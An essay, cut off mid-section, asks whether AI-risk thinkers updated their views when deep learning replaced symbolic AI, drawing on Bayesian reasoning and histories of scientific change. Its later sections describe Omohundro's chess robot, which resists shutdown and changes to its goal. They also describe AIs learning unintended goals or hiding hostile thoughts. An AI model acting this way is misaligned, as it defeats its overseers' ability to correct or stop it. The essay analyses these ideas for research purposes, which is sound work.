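# Did views on AI risk change when deep learning replaced earlier approaches to AI?

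## What changed in AI, and what it means to update a view

AI risk is the risk that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) escapes human control and causes human extinction or a comparable loss. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. The earliest organisation devoted to AI risk, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was founded in 2000, when most people expected advanced AI to come from programs that people write by hand or assemble from parts they understand. Since 2012, when neural networks began to beat other methods by wide margins at recognising images, AI has come to mean very large collections of numerical weights that are set by a training process rather than written by people.

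Did the people who worried about the older kind of AI revise their views when deep learning arrived, and should they have? These questions are about individuals rather than the field, where overall opinion can change as people join and leave, even if nobody changes their mind.

### Four ways to add 36 and 59

Symbolic AI, also called GOFAI ("good old-fashioned AI"), consists of explicit symbols and rules that people write. To add 36 and 59, a symbolic program follows the school method as a programmer spelled it out. It adds the right-hand digits, writes 5, carries 1 and adds the next column. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, also ran on hand-written rules. One rule identified an organism as a bacteroides, with a strength of 0.6, if it was Gram-negative, rod-shaped and anaerobic. A developer who disliked a conclusion could find and rewrite the rule that produced it.

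A cognitive architecture is more ambitious. It is a designed blueprint for a whole mind, with separate parts for memory, reasoning, learning and goals. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) describes two such blueprints, in which the parts and their connections are fixed and learning only fills the memories. The psychologist John Anderson developed ACT-R. Whitehill's *Understanding ACT-R* (2013) gives six if-then rules for it that are enough to add numbers of any length, and traces them through 36 + 23. On 36 + 59, the goal "add two numbers" would trigger a rule that creates a subgoal, to process the columns. Another rule would pick the rightmost column. The digits there make 15, so the rule for totals of ten or more would write 5 and set a carry of 1. In the next column, 3, 5 and the carry make 9, which the rule for totals below ten would write down. With no columns left,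 the last two rules would remove the subgoal and then the goal, leaving the answer, 95.

Everything in that run is stored in a known place: the current goal on a stack, facts such as 6 + 9 = 15 in one memory, and the rules in another. When several rules fit the situation, ACT-R scores each as *V* = *pG* − *C*, where *p* is the chance that the rule leads to the goal, *G* is what the goal is worth and *C* is the cost. A developer can read *G* and change it. A developer can also read what the system learns. After enough practice on one sum, for example, it may add a rule to write 59 when the goal is to add 36 and 23. But Whitehill complained that the definition of ACT-R was scattered over many publications that disagreed with one another, and that ACT-R had no account of what happens when goals conflict.

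A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from many numerical weights set by training rather than by hand. To train one to add, a developer lays out layers of simple units and supplies thousands of sums with their answers, but no rule for carrying digits. An automatic procedure then repeatedly adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error. Deep learning is this process on large networks with many layers. The developer can read and change any weight, but no single weight is a rule about addition. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explained in *Decomposing language models into understandable components* that researchers know exactly what arithmetic each unit performs, but not why that arithmetic produces the behaviour they see. Developers usually correct such a system by changing the examples or the scoring and training it again.

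A large language model is a large neural network trained on text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions. It can add, although its developers do not set out to build an adding machine. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how one Claude model adds 36 and 59. One computation estimates the rough size of the answer while another, running in parallel, works out the last digit exactly, and together they give 95. When a user asks the model how it found the answer, it describes carrying the 1, probably because it learned to explain sums from explanations that people had written. Other research describes the process differently. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate circuits for separate digit positions, and cites a proposal that language models place numbers along a helix and add them much as one adds turns of a clock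 hand. Both that paper and *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) say that there is still no unified account of how these models do arithmetic.

Developers can nonetheless read and edit some of what happens inside a model. When Anthropic replaced a model's internal representation of Texas with that of California, the model's answer to a question about the state capital changed from Austin to Sacramento. Similar methods found traces of a hidden goal in a model that researchers had trained to pursue one. But Anthropic's method for tracing a model's computation captured only a fraction of it, even on short prompts, and a person needed hours to analyze each prompt.

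The outlook for understanding neural networks improved in late 2026. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron (one of the network's units) contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that facts remain readable even though they are spread over many neurons. Their results on editing models, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, were mixed. They could steer a model's behaviour through its neurons about as well as with purpose-trained tools, but most of the methods they tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, proposed as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons in even the largest models. Chris Potts of Stanford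 University thought this little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which also reported an estimate by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because researchers can know what a neuron contributes and still be unable to say how billions of such contributions produce a decision.

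The most important difference for AI risk is probably where the system's goal is. In ACT-R it is in a labelled slot, but in a language model researchers have to search for it, and they cannot yet be sure they have found all of it.

### The parts of a view

A view on AI risk has at least four parts: how and when someone expects advanced AI to arrive, how likely they think catastrophe is, what argument they base that estimate on, and what research they think would help.

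A hypothetical researcher in 2005 expects a designed architecture around 2040, puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, fears that programmers will write down the wrong goal, and works on the mathematics of goals. By 2020, the same researcher expects a trained network by 2035, still puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, fears that training will instil goals that nobody chose, and works on looking inside networks. The arguments have changed thoroughly but the probability has not, so whether the researcher seems to have updated depends on which of the two is compared.

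*Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) discusses sociological theories in which people keep a few core beliefs more or less fixed and adjust their peripheral ones to fit. A critic of our imaginary researcher would say that the 20% was a core belief and the argument for it a peripheral one, which could be replaced when needed. The critic may be right, but the old argument may also have lost force just as new evidence of danger came in, so that the two happened to cancel out, and we can't tell which explanation is correct from the sequence of opinions alone.

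### How far evidence should move a belief

An update is a change in how strongly someone believes a claim, made in response to evidence. Bayes' rule gives its proper size. The rule is simplest in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that a belief of 20% becomes odds of 1 to 4. Then:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false)

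The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, and then sees evidence that is twice as likely if it won't as if it will. The likelihood ratio is 1/2, so the odds fall from 1:4 to 1:8, and the probability falls from 20% to about 11%. Two more pieces of evidence of the same strength, if all three are independent, bring the odds to 1:32, or about 3%. So a person who dismisses each piece of evidence as too weak to matter can end up far from the probability that the evidence supports.

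People who warned early about AI risk set this standard for themselves. In *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, MIRI co-founder Yudkowsky (2016) taught the odds form with a patient whose odds of being sick are also 1 to 4. A test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, so a positive result triples the odds to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%.

When the evidence is equally likely either way, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the belief should not change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) states that evidence supports a hypothesis only if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Much of the case for AI risk rests on architecture-neutral arguments, which are supposed to hold however people build the AI. If such an argument is right, and a very capable system with the wrong goal is equally dangerous whatever method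 produced it, then neural networks are no more likely to succeed in a world headed for catastrophe than in a safe one. Someone who accepts the argument should therefore not change their estimate of the risk just because the method changed.

A second formula shows what that claim of neutrality commits a person to. Where there are two possible routes to advanced AI, the overall probability of catastrophe is an average over them:

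P(catastrophe) = P(hand-built) × P(catastrophe if hand-built) + P(trained) × P(catastrophe if trained)

Suppose three people in 2005 thought advanced AI was equally likely to be hand-built or trained. Ann put the risk at 20% either way. Ben put it at 30% for hand-built AI and 10% for trained AI. Carla put it at 10% for hand-built AI and 30% for trained AI, because she thought a system that nobody can read would be harder to control. Each of them would have answered "20%" in a survey. Once it is clear that advanced AI will be a trained network, Ann should still say 20%, but Ben should say 10% and Carla 30%. Because their overall estimates in 2005 were the same, we need to know their reasons to tell how each should update, which is why what people wrote before 2012 matters so much.

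Because of this averaging, a person's present belief lies between the beliefs they would hold after each possible outcome, so the two outcomes cannot both raise it. Someone who takes the success of neural networks as evidence of danger, and would have taken the success of hand-built AI as evidence of danger too, is wrong about at least one of them.

This neutrality applies only to the switch in method, however. Deep learning also provided evidence about how fast AI improves, how much computing power it needs, and how systems behave once they can hold a conversation, and each of these facts has its own likelihood ratio. Ann has no reason to change her 20% because of the switch in method, but she may have plenty of reason to change it because of what the trained systems went on to do. She should revise her expected route in either case.

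### Changed minds and changed membership

A field's opinion can change because individuals change their minds (conversion) or because people enter and leave the field (replacement). According to Planck's principle, new scientific ideas win through replacement, as their opponents die and a new generation grows up with the ideas.

Say that 100 researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 5% on average. None of them changes their mind. Then 400 newcomers join, who average 10%. The field's average is now (100 × 5 + 400 × 10) ÷ 500 = 9%. It has nearly doubled without a single conversion. As long as nobody leaves, the general formula is:

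change in average = (veterans' share of the field now × change in the veterans' average) + (newcomers' share × gap between the newcomers and the old average)

In the example, this comes to 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 5 = 4 points, all from replacement. If the veterans had moved from 5% to 7% and the newcomers had averaged 9.5%, the field would have reached the same 9%, with 0.4 points from conversion and 3.6 from replacement. Departures can also change the average. If half of the original 100 had said 2% and half 8%, and those who said 2% had lost interest and left, the average would have risen from 5% to 8%.

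How much of a trend is attributed to conversion, meaning people changing their minds, depends partly on the method of calculation. *Visualizing the Dynamics of Opinion Change* divides a trend into changes in who is in the population, changes of mind within groups, and an interaction between the two. It finds the interaction negligible for American attitudes to interracial marriage, but the interaction can be large in a field that grows fivefold. If the original members of such a field all move by two points, their change of mind contributes 2 points when weighted by their share of the field at the start, which was all of it, and 0.4 points when weighted by their share at the end, which is a fifth.

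A population's views can shift because people change their minds and because younger people replace older ones, and both can happen at once. The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do* reports that Americans' support for gay marriage rose by about 30 percentage points within each generation from 2004, while older opponents died and younger supporters replaced them. The article treats this much change within generations as an exception among political issues, and survey research supports that. Kiley and Vaisey compared two models of how a person's answers to the same question change over the years. Under "active updating", each answer is the previous answer plus the effect of whatever has happened since, so changes last. Under "settled dispositions", each answer is a fixed personal baseline plus passing influences, so changes fade. Across 183 questions put to American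 adults, the settled model generally did better. Vaisey and Kiley's *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021) used a different statistical method and found that the settled model did better in 71% of 536 cases and active updating in 16%. Lasting change seemed to follow major public events.

Those results come from ordinary people's answers about politics, trust and churchgoing. Experts may well behave differently on a technical question, and the arrival of deep learning was a major event for anyone in AI. Still, the results make it unsafe to assume that a shift in a field's average means its members changed their minds. Showing that they did requires asking the same people at least three times, because somebody who said 5% and then 10% may have updated their view or may return to 5% next time.

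### What each explanation predicts

If people updated their views, the same named individuals should give different answers before and after the shift to deep learning, and keep giving the new ones. The direction of each change should follow from the person's earlier reasons, so Ben's number should fall and Carla's should rise. The timing of the changes should match events in AI.

If instead they had no reason to update on the danger, their probabilities should hold steady while their expected routes, their dates and probably their research plans change, since these depend on the method. Their writings from before 2012 should already make the argument without assuming anything about how people would build AI. It would also help if they had named an observation that would lower their probabilities.

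Someone who refuses to update will also keep giving the same probability, so we can detect the refusal only by reading what they wrote. Their early argument would depend on AI having hand-written goals or parts that people could understand. When that assumption failed, they would give a new argument for the same conclusion, perhaps without acknowledging that they had dropped the old one.

If newcomers caused the shift, the field's average opinion should move while veterans keep their views, newcomers should already differ from veterans when they arrive, and opinion should shift fastest when the field grows fastest. Whether newcomers caused it depends on where one draws the boundary of the field. A deep learning researcher who dismisses AI risk for twenty years, comes to fear it and takes up alignment research counts as a newcomer if the field is alignment, but as a veteran who changed their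 mind if the field is AI as a whole.

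## How scientists in other fields came to accept new theories

Historians, sociologists and economists have studied whether sciences change because veterans change their minds or because newcomers replace them. Everyone now accepts most of the theories they examined, so they could treat acceptance as the right answer, which nobody can do yet for AI risk.

### Planck's remark and Kuhn's use of it

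Planck's principle is named after the physicist Max Planck, who wrote in his autobiography that a new truth wins because its opponents eventually die. In an earlier book he wrote that opponents are seldom converted and that "it rarely happens that Saul becomes Paul", referring to the persecutor of Christians who became an apostle.

Planck was thinking of his own youth, when he reformulated the second law of thermodynamics and at first failed to win recognition for it. The episode fits the principle badly. In a 1988 paper on age and new theories, Peter Messeri pointed out that, by Planck's own dates, little more than ten years passed between his first attempts and "universal acceptance". Wilhelm Ostwald, a leader of the opposition, was only five years older than Planck, while Ludwig Boltzmann, whose work helped persuade other physicists, was fourteen years older.

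Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, quoted Planck in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn thought that scientists normally work within a paradigm, a framework of theories, methods and model solutions that shapes which puzzles they consider worth solving. They can normally judge each other's work by shared standards, but in a revolution supporters of rival paradigms use different standards, so no argument can compel a scientist to switch. Kuhn still expected most scientists to convert, a few at a time, and the last holdouts to die unconvinced.

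*Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?* (Sobchuk and Beheim, 2025) observes that Kuhn and many others assumed, on the basis of anecdotes, that the principle was correct. *Age and the Acceptance of Cliometrics* (Diamond, 1980) lists at least ten authors who endorsed it, some with qualifications, and two who disapproved.

### Evolution, oxygen and economic history

In 1978 Diamond, with David Hull and a third colleague, Tessner, tested the principle on British scientists' responses to evolution after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. The great majority had accepted evolution by 1869, and among them a scientist's age in 1859 had no relation to how quickly he accepted it. The small minority who still held out were almost ten years older on average. Fischer, in *Max Planck on innovation and age*, reports that age had no influence on the acceptance of evolution,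 which overlooks the greater age of the holdouts.

Age can also matter at one stage of a revolution and not at another. Messeri describes McCann's study of papers chemists wrote between 1760 and 1795, while Antoine Lavoisier's oxygen theory was replacing the older account of burning. Over the whole period, younger authors used the new theory more. But the earliest converts, between 1772 and 1777, were middle-aged men with close ties to Lavoisier. Younger chemists took the lead only after 1785, when the theory was already winning.

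Diamond's 1980 paper is a closer parallel to deep learning because it concerns a method, cliometrics, which applies economic theory and statistics to economic history. Diamond took 117 names from a 1977 directory of economic historians and classified each as a cliometrician or not. Those born later were more likely to be cliometricians, a pattern unlikely to be due to chance. But year of birth explained less than 10% of the variance in acceptance, so knowing a historian's age helped only a little in predicting whether they used the method.

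Tests like these are hard to run. Diamond also ran one on the acceptance of marginal utility, the theory that a good's value to a buyer depends on what one more unit adds. He had little confidence in the result because he had few cases and struggled to establish when each economist had accepted the theory. The people on his list of acceptors had also all been between 4 and 34 years old when the theory appeared in 1871, so the sample could not show whether older economists resisted it.

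### Geologists and moving continents

Plate tectonics is the theory that the Earth's crust consists of large plates that move slowly over the layer beneath. Before the 1960s most geologists believed that continents stay where they are. Alfred Wegener had proposed in the early twentieth century that they drift, but by the end of the 1920s almost all scientists dismissed his theory. Then in 1966 and 1967 several discoveries about the ocean floor, the Earth's magnetism and earthquakes supported the idea that continents move. According to the physicist Trefil, earth scientists abandoned their belief in fixed continents in less than five years, much too quickly for the change to have come from a new generation replacing the old one.

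Messeri read the publications of 96 North American earth scientists who were active in relevant research at the time and recorded the year each adopted the view that continents move. The few who had adopted it by 1963 were on average nineteen years further into their careers than the rest. For those who adopted it in 1964, the gap was twenty-three years. From 1966, as opinion shifted towards the theory, the gap narrowed and then reversed.

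He explained this by the professional risk of adopting a theory. While most colleagues think an idea disreputable, supporting it can damage a career, and scientists with secure posts and established names face the least risk. Once the idea is respectable, the risk disappears, and younger scientists adopt it faster because they are less committed to the old view. The explanation also fits the middle-aged chemists around Lavoisier. But the evidence for the early stage comes from few scientists, because hardly anyone had adopted plate tectonics before 1966.

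Scientists have sometimes accepted a theory before it was proven. The geophysicist Xavier Le Pichon, who took part in the shift to plate tectonics, recalls in *The “revolution” of Plate Tectonics* (2019) that he and his colleagues adopted the theory because it accounted efficiently for their measurements. He writes that when the community adopted it en masse, nobody had yet demonstrated it, and a few major observations seemed to contradict it. Geologists set those observations aside until someone could explain them.

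Wegener was right that continents move, but Trefil notes that he offered no workable explanation of what moved them and made other claims that are untrue. A geologist who rejected Wegener's theory in 1928 and accepted plate tectonics in 1968 may therefore have judged the evidence well both times.

### What happened when eminent life scientists died

Most sciences spend most of their time between revolutions. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, suggested that prominent scientists may have more power to hold back new ideas in these periods, because no overwhelming discovery makes those ideas hard to resist. They tested this by studying what happened to biomedical subfields when a leading figure died.

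"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" starts with 12,935 elite life scientists, about 5% of the relevant workforce, chosen by funding, citations, patents, prizes and membership of national academies. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Their median age at death was 61, and 41% died suddenly.

To find the subfields in which these "stars" had worked, the economists took every paper from a star's last five years that listed the star as last author, the usual position for the head of a laboratory. For each paper, they used an algorithm from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, to collect other articles on the same subject. The algorithm compares titles, abstracts and keywords, and does not use citations or collaborations. Ira Herskowitz, a yeast biologist who died in 2003, had 12 such papers and so accounts for 12 subfields. For his 1998 paper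 on how yeast forms spores, the algorithm returned 72 related articles.

This gave 3,076 subfields that had lost a star. The economists compared them with 31,142 subfields of stars who were still alive. Each match began with a paper from the same journal and year, with a similar number of authors and citations, by a living star within five years of the same age. One match for Herskowitz's yeast paper was a study of hepatitis C by the biophysicist Alan Perelson. The method, known as difference-in-differences, works as follows:

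effect of a death = change in output where the star died − change over the same years in the matched subfields

The subtraction removes any rise or fall that both groups have in common. Before the deaths, the two groups had been on similar paths.

After a star scientist died, papers by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7%, while papers by scientists who had never worked with the star rose by 8.6%. The rise among these outsiders kept growing for years. Co-authors had written only about 11% of the papers, so the outsiders' smaller percentage rise was enough to offset the loss. Total output rose by 5.2%, but that estimate is imprecise and the true figure could be zero. Only the co-authors' output fell, although Sobchuk and Beheim summarise the study as finding that subfields collapsed.

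The outsiders' papers were often important. The number in the top 1% by citations rose by about 38%, while the number in the least-cited quarter did not rise. The outsiders worked on central topics of the subfield but took their ideas from elsewhere. Papers that cited nothing from the subfield became about 14% more common, while papers that did cite it did not.

The growth came mainly from scientists with a record in other areas who had done little or nothing in this one, rather than from Planck's new generation. Only about 1% of the papers in these subfields came from scientists publishing for the first time. The outsiders' total output did not increase, so they wrote these papers in place of others. Their work did not overturn the subfield's accepted views. Stars who died younger account for most of the effect. The deaths of the oldest stars made little difference, though they should have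 made the most if new ideas had to wait for the oldest scientists to die.

Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders had stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge an eminent scientist. Few of the stars were in a formal position to block them by controlling grants or journals. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that review applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and only three edited journals. Outsiders' papers rose by about 18% after the death of a star with above-median funding, but by only about 1% after the death of a star with less.

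Some subfields stayed closed to outsiders even then. In the subfields of the most-cited stars, outsiders' papers rose by about 14% where relatively few of the star's co-authors had sat on NIH panels, but did not rise where more had. Outsiders also seemed to enter less where researchers agreed closely on questions and methods, or mostly wrote papers with one another. These comparisons are only suggestive, because many of the differences could be due to chance and the subfields may differ in other ways.

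The economists warn against applying their results to other sciences. They expect insiders to keep control where research needs expensive, specialised equipment, and change to come more easily where people work alone or in very small groups. The field of AI risk has fitted both descriptions, since its early theorists needed little more than time to write, but training a leading model today takes an enormous amount of computing power.

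### Age and new ideas in recent research

Part of the disagreement between studies comes from what they count. Some look only at people who arrive and others only at people who die or retire. Sobchuk and Beheim separated all the sources of change in 23,162 works of English-language fiction by 6,177 authors, published between 1850 and 1940, by tracking how much each author wrote on each topic. They used a version of the Price equation, which biologists use to study evolution:

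*R* × Δ*φ* = *i*(*φ*ᵢ − *φ*) − *e*(*φ*ₑ − *φ*) + *rδ*

Here *φ* is the average attention that authors gave to a topic in the earlier period, Δ*φ* is the change in that average, and *R* is the number of authors in the later period divided by the number in the earlier one. The first term on the right is the effect of newcomers, which is their number relative to the original group (*i*) times the gap between their average and the old one. The second term does the same for those who leave (*e*). In the last term, *r* is the share who stay and *δ* is the average change in their attention to the topic.

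The researchers first tested the method on simulated authors. When they made a topic spread through one cohort, the formula attributed the change to authors entering and leaving the field. When they made an event such as a war turn authors of all ages to the topic, it attributed the change to individuals. In the real novels, turnover mattered more than individual change, and arrivals mattered almost twice as much as departures. Turnover probably matters less in a science, because scientists, unlike novelists, can learn from experiments that their earlier ideas were mistaken.

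Some evidence suggests that younger scientists are more willing to try new things. Diverse: Issues In Higher Education reported on research that found them more open to building on other people's new ideas. *Serendipity in Science* (2023) studied what happened when a change in library cataloguing rules moved some journals and scientists came across work they had not been looking for. Afterwards, those earlier in their careers were slightly more likely to cite unfamiliar journals. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) found that senior scientists in every field were less willing to pursue AI-generated hypotheses, especially in the social sciences. They may have been resisting new ideas, or their experience may have helped them recognise weak ones.

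A 2026 dispute shows how hard it is to establish that ageing scientists slow progress. Cui and colleagues argued in *Science* that the end of mandatory retirement in the United States in 1994 led scientists there to cite older literature. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) replies that the articles US scientists cited were on average only about three months older than those cited in the United Kingdom, and that the data do not support the causal claim. Even if Cui and colleagues are right, citing older literature is weak evidence that anyone rejected a new theory.

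Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 206,130 scientists with careers of more than 40 years in *Scientists disrupt less but more persistently with career aging*. They called a paper disruptive if later papers cite it without citing the work it built on. Scientists became less likely to write disruptive papers as they aged, but their chance of writing a disruptive paper that later work built on and did not quickly displace rose from about 1% at the start of a career to about 2.2% by its fortieth year. In computer science and mathematics, however, that chance fell too. This is a reason to be cautious about applying results from geology to AI, although the study is about who produces new ideas, not who accepts them.

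### Why a forecast of danger is different

These studies measured what researchers did, not how confident they were. Messeri recorded when geologists adopted a theory in their published work, Diamond recorded whether historians used a method, and Azoulay and colleagues recorded who published in a subfield. A geologist who once thought moving continents were absurd but came to think them as likely as not would not appear in Messeri's data as having changed if he kept working in the old way. An outsider who enters a subfield after a star scientist's death may have held the same opinions for years.

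The evidence also differs in strength. Suppose that in 1965 one geologist thinks there is a 1% chance that continents move, and another thinks there is a 50% chance. New measurements then come in that are 1,000 times as likely if continents move as if they don't. By Bayes' rule, the geologists should update to about 91% and 99.9%. Evidence this strong brings people closer together even if they began far apart. If the measurements are only twice as likely, the geologists should update to about 2% and 67%. Both have then updated correctly, but they are further apart in percentage points than before.

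AI risk is closer to the second case. Nobody can check a forecast that advanced AI will cause extinction until advanced AI exists, and by then it may be too late to matter. Researchers can check related claims, such as whether training gives a system goals that nobody intended, but they disagree about how much more likely such findings are if AI is headed for catastrophe than if it isn't. Someone whose estimate of AI risk hasn't moved since 2010 may be ignoring the evidence, as someone who still defended fixed continents in 1980 was, or may think the evidence so far is about equally likely whether or not catastrophe is coming.

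AI researchers also have different incentives to change their minds than geologists did. Plate tectonics helped geologists explain their measurements, and a geologist who ignored it would soon have had little to contribute. An AI researcher who raises their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 20% gets no better experimental results and may feel obliged to change jobs. People who warn about AI for a living have the opposite incentive, because a lower estimate would weaken the case for their work.

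The classic tests also have a selection problem, because all the theories they examined won. A scientist who was slow to accept one was therefore slow to accept something true. If sociologists had studied how scientists responded to ideas that were exciting and wrong, slowness would have looked like good judgement. We don't know which way a well-informed person should have moved on AI risk, so we can't judge how well people reasoned from how quickly they changed their minds.

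### What to expect in AI

The success of neural networks was public and measurable, like the geological discoveries of 1966 and 1967. If AI researchers responded as geologists did, most should have switched to neural networks within five to ten years, including many who had built their careers on older methods. Age should explain little about who switched, except that the last holdouts should be older. Most of those who backed neural networks while the method was unpopular should have had secure positions. A survey of neural network researchers makes it possible to check some of these predictions.

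Opinion about danger should move less uniformly, because the evidence is weaker and people interpret it differently. More of any change in the field's average opinion should therefore come from turnover. That turnover would have to come from new arrivals, since too few people are likely to have died in the roughly fourteen years since 2012. If the newcomers resemble the outsiders in biomedicine, most will be experienced people from neighbouring fields who take up the main questions of AI risk but seldom cite those who first asked them. They could have arrived without any deaths in the field, although one or two dominant figures in a small field may have put outsiders off for a while.

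If deep learning researchers behaved like the geologists Messeri studied, eminent people late in their careers would have been the first to say they feared their own technology, because they had the least to lose while colleagues thought the fear disreputable. Younger researchers would have followed once it was safe to agree.

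## What people believed about AI risk before 2012

Most of the detailed arguments about AI risk from before deep learning date from 2000 to 2011. During that period, a few people connected with MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, developed a case for worrying about AI, and AI researchers responded. The earliest warnings are older and were mostly about machines that learn.

### Turing, Wiener and Good

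The mathematician Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would soon outstrip people, and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. A year earlier he had proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, and said its teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside. Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, wrote in 1960 about programs that improve at board games by playing them. He warned that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

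In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good added an argument that machine intelligence could increase rapidly. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design a still better machine, which could do the same again. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, opens its summary of the Singularity Institute's case with this "intelligence explosion". Good thought the first such machine would probably contain a vast artificial neural circuit. None of the three men's arguments depended on programmers writing a mind by hand.

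### Friendly AI

Good had said that the machine would have to be docile enough to tell people how to control it, but he had not said how to make it docile. Yudkowsky (2001) tried to answer that question in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which is almost as long as a book. "Friendly AI" was his name for AI that acts to benefit people and not harm them, however intelligent it becomes.

Yudkowsky told AI designers to plan as bridge engineers do, for far more traffic than they expect. They should assume that an AI could rewrite its own mind without help, that it would have nanotechnology (the ability to build things atom by atom), and that it would go from modest abilities to superintelligence in weeks or hours. They should also assume they would have no chance to correct a serious mistake. Most of these assumptions were safety margins, but Yudkowsky also thought the most likely outcome was a fast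 takeoff, in which AI goes from below human level to far above it too quickly for people to respond. He expected this to start from a "seed AI", a program that people had designed to improve itself.

He divided the problem into content (which decisions are right), acquisition (how the AI learns what is right) and structure (what makes the AI want to learn it), rather than proposing a list of rules for this AI. With a good enough structure, he wrote, programmers might need no formal theory of right and wrong, because the AI could ask them about hypothetical cases and the reasons for their answers, then generalise. He also warned readers not to take the boxes in his diagrams literally, since a goal might be a complex of memories and experiences rather than a single item of data. So in 2001 he expected an AI to learn much of its values, but he assumed that people would design the part that did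 the learning.

Yudkowsky mentions neural networks in this work in a table of assumptions that would make Friendly AI easier or harder to achieve. Two of its entries describe modern language models. He put "self-opaque neural nets" in the easier column, because an AI that does not understand its own network cannot skilfully rewrite its goals or resist changes by its programmers. He put "opaque cognition" in the harder column, because an AI whose thoughts people cannot read could probably hide hostile ones.

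In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a book chapter published in 2008, Yudkowsky (2006) used a neural network as an example of how Friendly AI could fail. He told a story, which he said might not be true, about researchers who trained a network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. It did well on photographs they had held back for testing, but failed when the army tried it. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

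Yudkowsky used the story against a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to train machines to recognise happiness in human faces and voices, and then to make human happiness their goal. Such a machine might behave well while it was weak, because making people smile would be its best way to produce smiles. Once it was powerful, it might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. The machine in this example learns the wrong goal from good examples, without anyone writing that goal down. Tests do not reveal the error because they only cover situations in which the right goal and the wrong one lead to the same behaviour. He made this argument about training six years before deep learning's breakthrough in image recognition.

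### The chess robot that resists being switched off

Hibbard's machine had a bad goal, but the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a harmless goal could be dangerous too. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems would develop certain "drives" unless designers took great care to prevent it. He summarised the argument in March 2008 at a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle roughly the full range of intellectual tasks. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he used a chess-playing robot as his example.

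The robot chooses whichever action it expects to lead to the most chess. In the notation of economics, it maximises expected utility:

expected utility of an action = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome given the action × value of the outcome)

Suppose a chess robot assigns a utility of 1 to each game it plays and 0 to everything else. If it lets its owner switch it off, it will play no more games, so its expected utility is 0. If it resists, it has a 10% chance of staying on and playing 1,000 more games, so its expected utility is 100. It therefore resists, even though nobody programmed it to value survival. For similar reasons, it tries to obtain more computers and energy, and to stop anyone changing its goal, since it would play less chess if it came to prefer draughts. The robot would act differently if its goal also gave enough weight to obeying its owner, which is why Omohundro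 wanted people to design such systems carefully.

He also argued that AI systems would become more like this robot as they improved themselves. An AI that can inspect and change itself has a reason to remove inconsistencies in its preferences, because they waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, for example, will drive in circles and waste fuel. A theorem in economics shows that an agent without such inconsistencies behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. The AI's goals might at first be implicit in a complicated algorithm, but before rewriting itself it would try to find them and state them explicitly, so that it did not lose them by accident.

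Omohundro said he did not care whether a system consisted of neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. He was largely right about self-protection, which only requires a system to plan ahead, keep the same goal and understand that it can be switched off. His prediction that an AI would make its goals explicit also requires the AI to be able to find those goals, and a neural network may have as much trouble reading its own weights as its developers do. His argument depends on defining an intelligent system as one that acts in the world to achieve a goal, so it does not cover a program that answers questions without trying to bring anything about.

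Some AGI researchers denied that the conclusion held for any machine. Mark Waser argued in 2008 that intelligent behaviour tends towards ethical behaviour, which would make a highly capable system less likely to harm people. Omohundro would presumably reply that cooperation benefits a system only while other agents are strong enough to matter.

### How fast an AI could improve itself

Omohundro's robot would be a catastrophe only if it became too powerful to stop. In his 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements, one improvement leads to about 1,667 in all before the process dies out. If each leads to 1.0006, the process can continue until it reaches a physical limit. An AI might therefore improve slowly for years and then suddenly improve much faster, without any large change in its design.

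Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this on a blog in late 2008 and again in person in 2011. Robin Hanson is an economist. One equation captures part of what they disagreed about:

rate of improvement = *k* × (ability)^*a*

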